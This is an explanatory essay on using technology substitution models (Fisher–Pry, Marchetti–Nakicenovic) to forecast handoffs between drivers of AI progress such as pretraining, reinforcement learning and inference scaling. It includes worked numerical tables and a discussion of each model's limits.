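# Technology substitution models applied to shifts between the drivers of AI progress

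## What a handoff between drivers of AI progress is

Technology substitution models describe how a new technology takes market share from an old one, as diesel locomotives did from steam. In the 1970s, Fisher and Pry modeled substitution between two technologies, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic extended the model to several in succession. These models are based on the observation that a new technology's market share tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again as the last users of the old technology give it up.

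Progress in artificial intelligence has several sources, or *drivers*, such as larger training runs and better data, and their relative importance has changed over the years. A *handoff* is a period in which one driver replaces another as the largest source of improvement. Many observers think a handoff began in late 2024. The question is whether a substitution model built for markets could forecast how this handoff, or the next, will run.

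### The drivers

These systems are mostly language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first stage of making one, the model works through an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next token. After each error, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections to make the right token more likely next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic, and call the total *compute*. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

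In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. In mathematics and coding, the score can come from an automatic check, such as whether the model's code passes its tests. RL is one part of *post-training*, which is all training after the first stage. Post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers. Many published figures are for post-training as a whole, so they give only an upper limit for RL.

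Inference is the use of a finished model. Inference scaling means improving results by using more compute on each answer, usually by having the model write out a long chain of intermediate steps first. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference scaling adds a cost to every question.

The remaining drivers, better data and better algorithms, let developers get more capability from a given amount of compute. Developers can filter out poor text, generate synthetic text, or write new tasks for RL. They can also change the model's design or how it trains. Researchers often measure the combined effect of these changes as compute saved. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, its efficiency gain is 3, and the "effective compute" is 3 times the compute the developer used. In a newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in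 AI, one researcher's best guess was that training efficiency improves about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The researcher also raises the possibility that most of the gain comes from better data rather than new algorithms.

Of these five drivers, pretraining, RL and inference are ways to use compute, while data and algorithms change what the compute achieves in each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead lists compute, algorithmic advances and data as the three inputs to progress. On that list, the move from pretraining to RL would count partly as more compute and partly as a better algorithm, so it might not look like a handoff.

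### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

From 2018 to 2023, AI developers made progress mainly by scaling up the same method. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. OpenAI increased pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model.

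By that time OpenAI had a different approach. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model in late 2024, reported that o1's performance kept improving with more RL and with more time spent thinking before each answer. Because RL and inference scaling arrived in the same product, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

OpenAI's next models provide the clearest case for a handoff. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, post-training alone drove 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models. But they also credited pretraining with significant gains at Anthropic, xAI and especially Google, so any switch at OpenAI was not industry-wide. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, left the matter open in a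 remark quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay. He said that from time to time "the underlying thing that is being scaled changes a bit", or developers add a new type of scaling to the old. A substitution model fits comfortably only if the new type of scaling replaces the old.

Figures for the balance in 2026 are scattered and measure different things. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining. Half a year later, Kourabi and Patel put post-training at around 5% of pretraining compute at the Chinese developer Qwen. They put the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at its launch at probably below 5%, though Google had raised it for Gemini 3.

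Cursor, a company that makes coding software, is at the other extreme. It reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining that model. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor said that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL". But that model starts from an openly available base, and a firm that doesn't have to pretrain its own base will naturally put its compute into the later stages. The figure shows that putting most of the compute into those stages can produce a competitive product, but it is weak evidence about how the largest developers divide their budgets.

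Two other signs from 2026 point in opposite directions. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, a contractor that supplies training data to several large developers, now works mostly on RL. This reflects one vendor's orders, which track demand for a contractor's work rather than FLOP. Meanwhile, OpenAI went back to pretraining, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*.

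RL's share of training compute may keep growing as budgets do. The scaling law in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) implies that the optimal share for RL rises with total compute, although this is an extrapolation to training runs that nobody carried out. Epoch AI found too little public data on leading developers' post-training compute to estimate a reliable growth trend.

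### Why a handoff upsets extrapolation

Forecasters usually plot some measure of AI progress against time and extend the line, which works as long as whatever produced the trend continues. Each GPT release up to GPT-4 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. It used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to OpenAI's focus on scaling post-training on a smaller model. A forecaster who extended the pretraining trend would have greatly overestimated GPT-5's size, but it would also have been wrong to conclude from the stall in pretraining that capabilities would stall.

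A line fitted just after a handoff begins can also mislead, because a new driver starts small and can grow for a while at an unsustainable rate. If RL takes 1% of a training budget, multiplying RL spending by ten raises the total by only 9%. If RL takes 30%, the same tenfold increase makes the total 3.7 times as large. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* uses this reasoning to project that compute for reasoning training can grow very fast for a while but must then slow to the growth rate of overall training compute, about 4× a year, and that progress in reasoning models may slow with it.

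Even if compute kept growing at a steady rate, each unit of it might yield different gains under the new driver. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay makes this argument by counting bits of information. In pretraining, each token of text gives the model about 3 bits to learn from for most of the run. In RL on pass-or-fail tasks, the model may generate more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single result, which carries at most 1 bit. On the longest tasks, an attempt might take a million tokens, which puts the information available per unit of compute at roughly a millionth of the pretraining figure.

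The essay presents these numbers as upper limits on what a model could learn, not as measurements of what it does learn. It also notes that a bit about whether a task succeeded may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of a hasty forum comment. RL has worked very well in mathematics and coding. The essay's guess is that the drawback will be narrower progress, with large gains on the tasks developers train for and smaller ones elsewhere. If that is right, the same improvement on a benchmark would indicate less general improvement after the handoff than before it.

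A handoff need not slow progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes DNA sequencing among its historical analogues. Sequencing improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 because new methods kept arriving, so extrapolating from the first method would have greatly underestimated later progress. The pace under one driver is poor evidence for the pace under the next, and a forecast based on it can be too high or too low.

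### Shares, odds and the logistic curve

Substitution models avoid part of this difficulty by forecasting a share instead of a level. A share, $f$, is the fraction of some whole that belongs to one technology or driver, so all the shares add up to one. A share cannot grow exponentially for long because it cannot exceed 100%. The *odds*, $f/(1-f)$, compare the new driver's share with that of everything else and have no upper limit. For example, a share of 20% means odds of 0.25, and a share of 50% means odds of 1.

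Suppose a new driver starts with 10% of the total and its odds double every year. (The numbers are invented.)

| Year | Odds | Share | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10% | −2.20 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 18% | −1.50 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 31% | −0.81 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 47% | −0.12 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 64% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 3.56 | 78% | 1.27 |
| 6 | 7.11 | 88% | 1.96 |

The share gains 8 points in the first year, 17 in the fourth and 10 in the sixth. This is the S-shape, and its name is the *logistic curve*. The last column holds the natural logarithm of the odds, or *log odds*, which rises by the same 0.69 every year. So the logistic curve, awkward to extend by eye, becomes a straight line:

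$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = k\,(t - t_0)$$

Here $t$ is time, $k$ is the yearly rise in the log odds (0.69 in the example), and $t_0$ is the time when the share reaches 50%, where the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero. Extending the line through the log odds for years 0 to 2 alone shows that it crosses zero at about year 3.2. An exponential curve through the shares for years 0 and 2 would pass 100% soon after year 4, which is impossible for a share.

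If two quantities each grow by a constant percentage a year, the ratio of the faster-growing one to the slower one also grows by a constant percentage a year. This ratio is the odds, and when it grows this way, the faster one's share of the total follows a logistic curve exactly.

The proposal, then, is to treat the drivers of AI progress as technologies competing for a market. It has four steps:

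1. Choose a whole, such as total training compute or total improvement on some measure, and divide it among the drivers so that their shares add up to one.
2. Record the shares over several years.
3. Convert them to log odds and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line and read off when the new driver overtakes the old one.

With two drivers, one overtakes the other when its share passes 50%, but when there are more, a driver can become the largest with a share well below half. Nearly all the difficulty is in assigning these shares. A compute budget is straightforward to divide up, but it is much less clear what it would mean for RL to be responsible for 40% of an improvement.

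### Arrival, takeover and pace

Substitution models address only how fast a new driver's share will grow after the driver appears. They don't address when it will appear or how fast AI will progress in total, though the three questions are easy to confuse.

Substitution models cannot predict when a new driver will arrive because they need a share to start from. A driver with no share has odds of zero, and zero has no logarithm, so there is no line to extend. A forecaster in 2021 with perfect records of pretraining compute could not have used them to predict the date of o1. The same limit applies to whatever comes after RL. A curve for pretraining and RL assumes that they will remain the only two drivers, so it fails if a third takes share from both.

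The same curve of shares is also compatible with almost any change in the total. If the table is read as shares of training compute, RL is the new driver and pretraining is the old one. RL's odds double every year if RL compute grows eightfold a year and pretraining compute grows fourfold, which makes total compute about 30,000 times larger after six years. They also double every year if RL compute doubles and pretraining compute stays flat, but the total then grows only about sevenfold over the six years. If RL compute stays flat and developers halve pretraining compute every year, RL's odds still double each year, while the total falls by 89% over the same period. RL overtakes pretraining at year 3.2 in all three cases.

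## How one technology replaces another: the Fisher–Pry model

Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, turned the S-shaped curve of market shares into a forecasting method. Economists already knew the curve. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, trace it to two earlier studies. In 1957 Griliches showed that hybrid corn replaced traditional seed along a similar S-shaped curve in each American state he studied, though it started a few years later in some and took longer in others. In 1961 Mansfield studied how 12 innovations spread among firms in four industries. He argued that firms adopt an innovation faster when it is more profitable or requires less investment. Fisher and Pry's method requires only a record of market shares, without data on profits or investment.

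### The assumptions and the equation

Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, in *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, list the model's three assumptions. First, many technical advances amount to replacing one way of meeting a need with another. Second, the new way often replaces the old one completely. Fisher and Pry held that a substitution that has reached a few percent of the market will run to completion. Third, the percentage growth rate of the new technology's share is proportional to the share that the old technology still holds:

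$$\frac{1}{f}\frac{df}{dt} = 2\alpha\,(1-f)$$

Here $f$ is the new technology's share and $\alpha$ is a constant that differs from one substitution to the next. (The 2 is only Fisher and Pry's convention.) At a share of 1%, almost the whole market is left to win, and the share grows at nearly the full rate $2\alpha$. At 50% it grows at half that rate, and at 90% at a tenth of it. The solution is

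$$\frac{f}{1-f} = e^{2\alpha(t-t_0)}$$

where $t_0$ is the time when the two technologies split the market evenly. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the straight line from the previous section, with $2\alpha$ as the yearly rise $k$ in the log odds.

Fisher and Pry measured the speed of a substitution by its *takeover time*, the time the new technology needs to go from 10% to 90% of the market. At 10% its odds are 1/9, and at 90% they are 9, so the odds have to grow 81-fold. The takeover time is therefore

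$$t_s = \frac{\ln 81}{2\alpha} \approx \frac{4.39}{2\alpha}$$

In the previous section's example, where the odds doubled every year, the takeover time is 6.3 years.

### The seventeen substitutions

Fisher and Pry fitted the model to seventeen substitutions. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978) lists them with their takeover times and midpoints.

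| New technology / old technology | Takeover time (years) | Year at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic / natural rubber | 58 | 1956 |
| Synthetic / natural fibers | 58 | 1969 |
| Plastic / natural leather | 57 | 1957 |
| Margarine / butter | 56 | 1957 |
| Electric-arc / open-hearth specialty steels | 47 | 1947 |
| Water-based / oil-based house paint | 43 | 1967 |
| Open-hearth / Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 |
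| Sulfate / tree-tapped turpentine | 42 | 1959 |
| Titanium dioxide / lead and zinc oxide pigments | 26 | 1949 |
| Plastic / hardwood floors in homes | 25 | 1966 |
| Plastic / other hulls for pleasure boats | 20 | 1966 |
| Organic / inorganic insecticides | 19 | 1946 |
| Synthetic / natural tire fibers | 17.5 | 1948 |
| Plastic / metal in cars | 16 | 1981 |
| Basic-oxygen / open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 |
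| Detergent / soap (US) | 8.75 | 1951 |
| Detergent / soap (Japan) | 8.25 | 1962 |

To compare a 58-year substitution with an 8-year one, Fisher and Pry measured time in units of half the takeover time, counting from the midpoint:

$$\tau = \frac{2(t-t_0)}{t_s}, \qquad \frac{f}{1-f} = 9^{\tau}$$

On this scale every substitution should pass 10% at $\tau=-1$, 50% at 0 and 90% at 1. When Fisher and Pry plotted all seventeen on one graph, the points fell close to a single curve. The main outliers came from synthetic rubber, which governments promoted heavily during the Second World War.

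The match is less impressive than it looks, because rescaling gives every case the same midpoint and slope. The graph therefore tests only whether each substitution followed a logistic curve. This is still a real test, since a substitution that stalled halfway or sped up late would have stood out.

The evidence for the second assumption, that substitutions run to completion, is weaker. On the fitted curves, only seven of the seventeen substitutions had passed 90% by 1971. Completion was still a forecast for the other ten, including plastic in cars, which was at about 6% and ten years from its midpoint. A list of substitutions also tends to leave out technologies that won a few percent of a market and then faded. Peterka and Fleck recall one candidate, the airship, which lost to the airplane.

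*Killer Technologies* (Coccia, 2019) quotes Fisher and Pry's warning that the speed of a substitution reflects the "unbalance" between the competitors. The takeover time should therefore not be read as a measure of technical progress. Two technologies that both improve quickly can take decades to change places if neither gains much on the other.

### Forecasting from two readings

Suppose a new technology goes from 2% of a market to 10% in two years. Its odds rise from 0.0204 to 0.111, a factor of 5.44. The natural logarithm of 5.44 is 1.69, so the log odds rise by 0.85 a year. For the share to go from 10% to 50%, the odds must grow ninefold, which takes $\ln 9 / 0.85$, or about 2.6 years. The takeover time is twice that, about 5.2 years.

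Now suppose that the first reading was off by a single percentage point.

| True first share | Yearly rise in log odds | Wait from 10% to 50% | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.20 | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 2% | 0.85 | 2.6 years | 5.2 years |
| 3% | 0.64 | 3.4 years | 6.9 years |

The wait is almost twice as long if the first reading is 3% as it is if the reading is 1%. The same error in the second reading changes the wait less. If the true share after two years was 9%, the wait is 2.9 years, and if it was 11%, the wait is 2.3 years.

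Log odds depend on proportions, so an error of one percentage point matters more at a 2% share, where it is half the value, than at a 10% share, where it is a tenth. It moves the log odds by roughly 0.5 around 2%, 0.11 around 10%, and 0.04 around 50%. The earliest readings, which forecasters most want to use because they give the most warning, can therefore distort the fit the most. A sensible fit gives them less weight unless they are very precise. The available figures for post-training's share of compute at Qwen and Google are outside estimates of around 5% or less, which puts them in the range where small errors matter most.

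Even accurate early readings can mislead. Marchetti and Nakicenovic, who applied the method to energy at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, warned that new energy sources often grow unusually fast at the start, on capital from outside the industry. They called this an "investment in faith". Growth then pauses and resumes at a lower rate, because the new industry has to fund its own growth. The slowdown usually comes when the source has 2% or 3% of the market, but natural gas tended to keep up the faster pace until about 10%.

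A line fitted to data from before the break will put the midpoint too early. When Marchetti and Nakicenovic saw no break in the data, they suspected that it was still to come and often used the rate from earlier substitutions in the same system. AI has had few shifts between drivers of progress, perhaps only one, so a forecaster has few earlier rates to use.

### Why the curve is logistic

Fisher and Pry took the proportionality in their third assumption from observation, but it also follows from the arithmetic of two quantities growing at constant rates, as in the previous section. If the new technology's output $N$ grows at rate $g$ and the old one's output $M$ grows at rate $h$, the new technology's odds are

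$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{N}{M} = \frac{N_0}{M_0}\,e^{(g-h)t}$$

where $N_0$ and $M_0$ are the starting outputs. This is the Fisher–Pry solution with $2\alpha = g-h$. Nobody has to imitate anybody, and the old technology doesn't have to shrink. Soap and detergent output in Japan both grew for a while in the 1950s, even as detergent gained share.

The two growth rates can also vary, as long as the gap between them stays constant. In a market of fixed size, the new technology's growth must slow as fewer customers are left to switch, while the old technology's decline speeds up. The new technology's share still follows a logistic curve if the gap stays the same. A recession that takes the same number of percentage points off both growth rates doesn't change the path of the share. This is one reason shares can follow a smooth curve while output fluctuates.

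The harder question is why the gap should stay constant for decades. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, offered an economic answer. Assume that an established technology has to pay for its own expansion out of profits. Let $p$ be the market price, $c$ the cost of producing a unit, and $a$ the capital needed to raise output by one unit. The growth rate of each technology is then

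$$\frac{p-c}{a}$$

If both technologies sell at the same price and need the same capital per unit, subtracting one growth rate from the other removes the price:

$$2\alpha = \frac{c_{\text{old}}-c_{\text{new}}}{a}$$

For example, a hypothetical cost advantage of $10 a unit and a capital requirement of $50 give a rate of 0.2 a year and a takeover time of 22 years. Halving the capital requirement halves the takeover time. Consistent with Mansfield, more profit speeds up adoption and more investment slows it down. Price swings do not affect the result, and Peterka found that fluctuations in costs largely average out over time.

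Spinrad (1980), in *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters*, objected that Peterka's pricing assumptions are those of a centrally planned economy and that the derivation does not apply to market economies. If Spinrad is right, Peterka's explanation for a constant gap fails in most of the economies from which Fisher and Pry drew their examples. The arithmetic still holds, but it applies only if the gap is constant.

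In the 1978 report, Fleck gave a different explanation, in which a technology spreads through many small, unconnected decisions, much as flu spreads through chance contacts. This process also produces a logistic curve, so a good fit cannot show which process is occurring. On Fleck's account, the rate has to be estimated from data on the substitution itself, after it has begun.

RL's share of compute budgets follows the Fisher–Pry curve if RL compute keeps growing faster than pretraining compute by the same margin. That margin depends on a handful of developers, who can change it from one model to the next, so individual decisions average out less than they would in a market with millions of buyers.

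### Substitutions that stop short

Some customers may never switch to a new technology. In Dattee and colleagues' simulation model, buyers adopt a technology only when it offers enough performance for its price, and the threshold varies from buyer to buyer. If the technology stops improving before it meets the most demanding buyers' thresholds, those buyers don't adopt it, and the substitution ends below 100%.

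The equation can accommodate this if the forecaster replaces the whole market with $F$, the part open to the new technology. Then $f/(F-f)$ grows exponentially. But early data contain almost no information about $F$.

In the earlier example, the new technology's share rose from 2% to 10% in two years. If 40% of the market were locked, the share midway through that period would have been 4.6%, compared with 4.5% with no locked segment. A year after reaching 10%, the share would be about 20% instead of 21%. Hardly any real data could distinguish the two cases at that point. But with the locked segment, the new technology would take 3.7 years to go from 10% to 50%, instead of 2.6, and its share would never exceed 60%.

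Many of Fisher and Pry's cases cover narrow markets, such as pleasure boats and specialty steels. A narrow definition excludes uses in which the new technology cannot compete, so full substitution is more likely. A forecaster can also define the market narrowly, but has to do so before knowing where the substitution will stop. Marchetti and Nakicenovic found that when more than two technologies compete, a technology's growth usually ends before full substitution.

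The old technology can also improve in response to the new one, as sailing ships did after steamships began to compete with them. Researchers call this a *sailing-ship effect*. It narrows the gap in growth rates and delays the takeover, whereas Fisher and Pry assumed that the rate does not change once a substitution is under way. Dattee and colleagues reproduced the delay in their simulation by letting the old technology improve. OpenAI's return to pretraining for GPT-5.5 could similarly slow the growth of RL's share, if pretraining and RL are rivals.

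### Early growth that is not exponential

While a new technology's share $f$ is small, $1-f$ is close to 1, and the Fisher–Pry equation reduces to exponential growth. Jin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems*, tested this prediction in four settings where people usually replace one thing with another. Their data covered 885 mobile phone models in a northern European network, 126 car models in North America, 2,672 iPhone apps, and 6,399 scientific fields that researchers had moved into.

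For each product or field, they compared exponential and logistic curves with a *power law*, in which the total grows as $t^{\eta}$, where $t$ is the time since launch and $\eta$ is a constant. Exponential growth multiplies the total by the same factor every month, while a power law multiplies it by the same factor each time the product's *age* doubles, so percentage growth is very fast just after launch and then slows. The power law fit better for 98.6% of phones, 83.5% of cars, 79.6% of apps and 74.1% of scientific fields.

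A power law can fit a curve better than the alternatives without fitting it well. Jin and colleagues found that a power law matched between 27% and 38% of the curves in each dataset very closely ($R^2$ of at least 0.99). But their method doesn't seem to be biased toward power laws. In tests reported in the paper's supplement, it correctly identified 499 of 500 artificial logistic curves. It also classified 89% of 168 flu outbreaks as exponential, as epidemic theory predicts.

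The phone records suggested a mechanism. People were more likely to switch to a model that was already popular, which on its own would produce exponential growth. But the attraction of a model also fell in inverse proportion to its age, because rivals kept arriving at a steady rate. Together these give

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{N}{t}$$

where $N$ is the number of users. The solution for the early period is $N \propto t^{\eta}$. At ten weeks old, a phone model gains users at a tenth of the weekly percentage rate it had at one week.

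It is unclear how far this applies to the Fisher–Pry model. Jin and colleagues counted the cumulative users or sales of single products, while Fisher and Pry tracked the market shares of whole technologies. Each smartphone model could follow a power law while smartphones as a class replaced older phones along a logistic curve, because new models would keep restarting the fast early phase of growth. RL as a whole is more like smartphones as a class, but a particular RL method might behave more like a single smartphone model, because newer methods keep appearing and competing with it.

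If early growth does follow a power law, a straight line through the first few log odds will be too steep. Suppose the technology that went from 2% to 10% in two years was one year old at the first reading and three at the second. Its share grew fivefold while its age tripled, so under a power law it would grow fivefold again, to 50%, by age nine. That is six years after the second reading, compared with 2.6 years in the logistic forecast. Saturation, which this calculation ignores, would make the wait longer.

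With only two readings, both curves fit perfectly. A third reading one year later would help distinguish them, since the logistic curve predicts a share of 21% and the power law 15%.

Unlike a logistic fit, a power law also requires a launch date. If the technology was two years old at the first reading instead of one, the same data imply a wait of four years instead of six. The launch date is clear for a phone but less so for RL, which a forecaster could date from o1's announcement in late 2024 or from the earlier research that led to it.

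## How several technologies succeed one another: the Marchetti–Nakicenovic model

The Fisher–Pry model handles one new technology and one old one, but many markets contain more. Wood, coal, oil and natural gas supplied energy at the same time for much of the twentieth century. *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (Marchetti, 1975) treated them as rival products, like brands of soap, and added one rule to the Fisher–Pry model so it could cover all four. In 1979, Marchetti and Nakicenovic published a full algorithm based on that rule. A forecaster who wants to include inference scaling alongside pretraining and RL needs a model of this kind.

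### Why three shares cannot all be logistic

With two technologies, one logistic curve determines both shares. The old technology's odds are the reciprocal of the new one's (1/4 when the new one's are 4), so their log odds are equal and opposite, and both follow straight lines over time.

The shares of three technologies cannot all follow logistic curves. A rising logistic share eventually approaches 100%, and a falling one was close to 100% at some time in the past, so there can be only one of each. The third share would have to stay constant, but then the rising one could never approach 100%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic, in a 1978 summary with Peterka and Fleck, therefore let one technology at a time depart from the logistic curve and gave it whatever share the others left.

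In an invented example, technology A, the oldest, starts with 80% of the market, and its log odds fall by 0.8 a year. Technology C, the newest, starts with 1%, and its log odds rise by 0.9 a year. Technology B starts with the remaining 19% and is growing. If a forecaster fits a separate logistic curve to B's shares in years 0 and 1, the forecasts for the three technologies add up to 109% of the market in year 3 and 168% in year 6.

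### The algorithm

Nakicenovic (1979), in *Software Package for the Logistic Substitution Model*, published a computer program for the calculation. It has six steps:

1. Convert each technology's output into a share of the total, and number the technologies by date of entry, oldest first.
2. For each technology in logistic growth or decline, fit a straight line to its log odds by least squares. In the energy studies, the data for these fits covered between 20 and 130 years.
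3. Find the oldest technology whose share is still growing. This technology, $j$, enters its *saturation phase* and receives the remainder:

$$f_j(t) = 1-\sum_{i\neq j} f_i(t)$$

4. Track the log odds of that remainder, $y_j = \ln\frac{f_j}{1-f_j}$. After the share has peaked, end the saturation phase at the time $t^*$ when the ratio of curvature to slope, $y_j''/y_j'$, reaches its minimum.
5. From $t^*$ on, let technology $j$ decline along a straight line that continues from the level and slope it has reached:

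$$\ln\frac{f_j}{1-f_j} = y_j(t^*) + y_j'(t^*)\,(t-t^*)$$

6. Give the remainder to the next-oldest technology and return to step 4. Stop when the youngest technology has entered saturation or the forecast period ends.

The rule in step 4 is meant to find the moment when the decline is closest to logistic. The slope $y'$ is the yearly change in the log odds, and the curvature $y''$ is the yearly change in that slope. In a logistic decline, the log odds follow a straight line, so the curvature is zero. Just after the peak, the log odds bend sharply downward, and the ratio $y''/y'$ is large. The ratio shrinks as the line straightens, but it can grow again when another technology enters the market and reduces the remainder. The minimum falls between these two bends.

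Marchetti and Nakicenovic had no theoretical argument for this rule and chose it because it worked in a number of past substitutions. They then applied the method to about 300 examples and reported a consistently good fit. The examples came from only 60 datasets, so they amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests.

The model makes the strong assumption that only one technology saturates at a time. It also assumes that new technologies grow along their own curves regardless of what they compete against, and that they do not affect technologies already in decline. The saturating technology's share is whatever remains after subtracting the others, so its cost and quality do not enter the calculation, and any error in the other curves carries over into its share. A technology in decline never recovers in this model, so if OpenAI's return to pretraining for GPT-5.5 raised pretraining's share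 after a decline, the model could not represent it.

The forecast also depends on the order in which the technologies entered the market. The algorithm gives the remainder to the oldest growing technology first, but RL and inference scaling both reached the market in o1, so a forecaster would have to decide which of them is older.

### Three technologies, year by year

In the example, A is already declining, so B is the oldest technology still growing and receives the remainder from the start.

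| Year | A | B | C | Log odds of B | Curvature / slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | −1.45 | |
| 1 | 64.3% | 33.3% | 2.4% | −0.69 | |
| 2 | 44.7% | 49.6% | 5.8% | −0.02 | |
| 3 | 26.6% | 60.3% | 13.1% | 0.42 | |
| 4 | 14.0% | 59.0% | 27.0% | 0.36 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 6.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 3.2% | 27.7% | 69.1% | −0.96 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 1.5% | 13.9% | 84.6% | −1.82 | 0.03 |
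| 8 | 0.7% | 6.2% | 93.1% | −2.71 | 0.01 |

B grows as long as A loses share faster than C gains it. B peaks at 61% in year 3.4, when both rates are 13 percentage points a year. The 1978 summary found that the main sources of world energy peaked at 60% to 70%.

After the peak, the yearly drop in B's log odds grows from 0.54 between years 4 and 5 to 0.86 between years 6 and 7, and then changes little. From that point B's log odds fall in an almost straight line, and the ratio in the last column is close to zero.

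A forecaster who applied the switching rule literally would not switch B to its own line until about year 12, when the ratio reaches its minimum and B has less than 0.2% of the market. The delay hardly affects B's share, which in year 10 is 1.07% without the switch and 1.14% if the forecaster switches B in year 7.

The timing matters once a fourth technology, D, enters. Suppose D reaches 1% of the market in year 8 and its log odds also rise by 0.9 a year. D's early growth reduces B's share, so the ratio now reaches its minimum much sooner, around year 6.4, when B has 21%. From then on B declines along its own line, and C's share is the remainder.

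| Year | D | B without the switch | B with the switch | C with the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.4% | 13.5% | 13.7% | 84.4% |
| 8 | 1.0% | 5.2% | 6.2% | 92.2% |
| 9 | 2.4% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 94.6% |
| 10 | 5.8% | −4.7% | 1.1% | 93.0% |
| 11 | 13.1% | −12.6% | 0.5% | 86.4% |
| 12 | 27.0% | −26.8% | 0.2% | 72.8% |

Without the switch, C and D both keep growing after B's share reaches zero, so B's share turns negative. With the switch, C stops following its logistic curve and loses share to D. C peaks at about 95%, much higher than B, because its successor arrived later.

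### When the newcomer's early growth is subsidised

The early slowdown, or kink, at 2% or 3% of the market is a bigger problem when there are several technologies, because an error in the new technology's curve directly affects the forecast for the saturating one.

Suppose C's log odds rise by 0.9 a year until C reaches 3%, shortly after year 1, and by 0.6 a year after that. B then peaks at 72% around year 4.3, later and higher than in the original forecast. In year 6 it still has 62% of the market, more than twice the 28% in the table. A forecaster with data only for years 0 and 1 would have had no sign of the slowdown in C's growth.

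Marchetti and Nakicenovic faced this problem with natural gas in West Germany. Oil had taken about 25 years to go from 1% to 50% of that market, but the line for gas implied only 15. They found this suspiciously fast and warned that they might be overestimating the growth of gas, since the data contained no kink. They suggested that the fast phase lasts longer for gas in general because suppliers can use an existing distribution network and at first need to build only the long-distance pipelines. RL might have a similar advantage, since developers can run it in data centers they already built for pretraining.

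Nuclear power was even harder to forecast. It supplied about 2% of the world's energy, so any sudden change in the slope of its curve was probably coming soon. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had a starting point for the curve but no reliable slope. They based the slope on plants that were planned or under construction, so this part of the forecast was an assumption about investment.

### When a new technology arrives

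This model, like Fisher and Pry's, cannot predict when a new technology will enter. Marchetti and Nakicenovic argued that this was tolerable for world energy because new energy sources grow slowly. They estimated that a new source takes about 100 years to go from 1% of the world market to 50%. On a logistic curve, it would have only about 9% after 50 years, so a forecast that left it out would still be roughly right for decades.

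By the same calculation, a forecast that omits a new technology goes wrong much sooner in a faster market. A technology always has about 9% of the market halfway through the time it takes to climb from 1% to 50%. C in the example takes 5.1 years to make this climb, so a forecast that omitted C would start to go badly wrong after about two and a half years. Marchetti and Nakicenovic advised caution even for West Germany, where the climb took 20 or 30 years. If drivers of AI progress replace one another within a few years, a forecast that includes only the known drivers will be useful for a correspondingly short time.

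Omitting a future technology from the model distorts the forecast most for the youngest technology included. Older technologies are already in decline, and in the model newcomers do not affect them. The youngest has nothing to replace it, so it eventually takes the whole market. Marchetti found that without nuclear power or another new source, his model predicted that the United States would run entirely on natural gas, a result he called absurd. A model with only pretraining, RL and inference scaling would likewise predict that whichever came last would eventually take the entire share.

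To limit the problem, the researchers assumed that a new source, solar or fusion power, would appear in 2000 and grow as fast as nuclear, and then checked which forecasts changed. This tests how much a forecast depends on the list of technologies, but it provides no evidence about when the next one will arrive.

### Peterka's derivation from costs

Peterka tried to replace these empirical rules with an economic explanation. Each established technology again grows at the rate $(p-c)/a$. If all of them need the same capital per unit, $a$, the price $p$ cancels as it did with two technologies, and the ratio of any two shares changes at a constant rate set by the difference in their unit costs, $c$:

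$$\ln\frac{f_i(t)}{f_j(t)} = \ln\frac{f_i(0)}{f_j(0)} + \frac{c_j-c_i}{a}\,t$$

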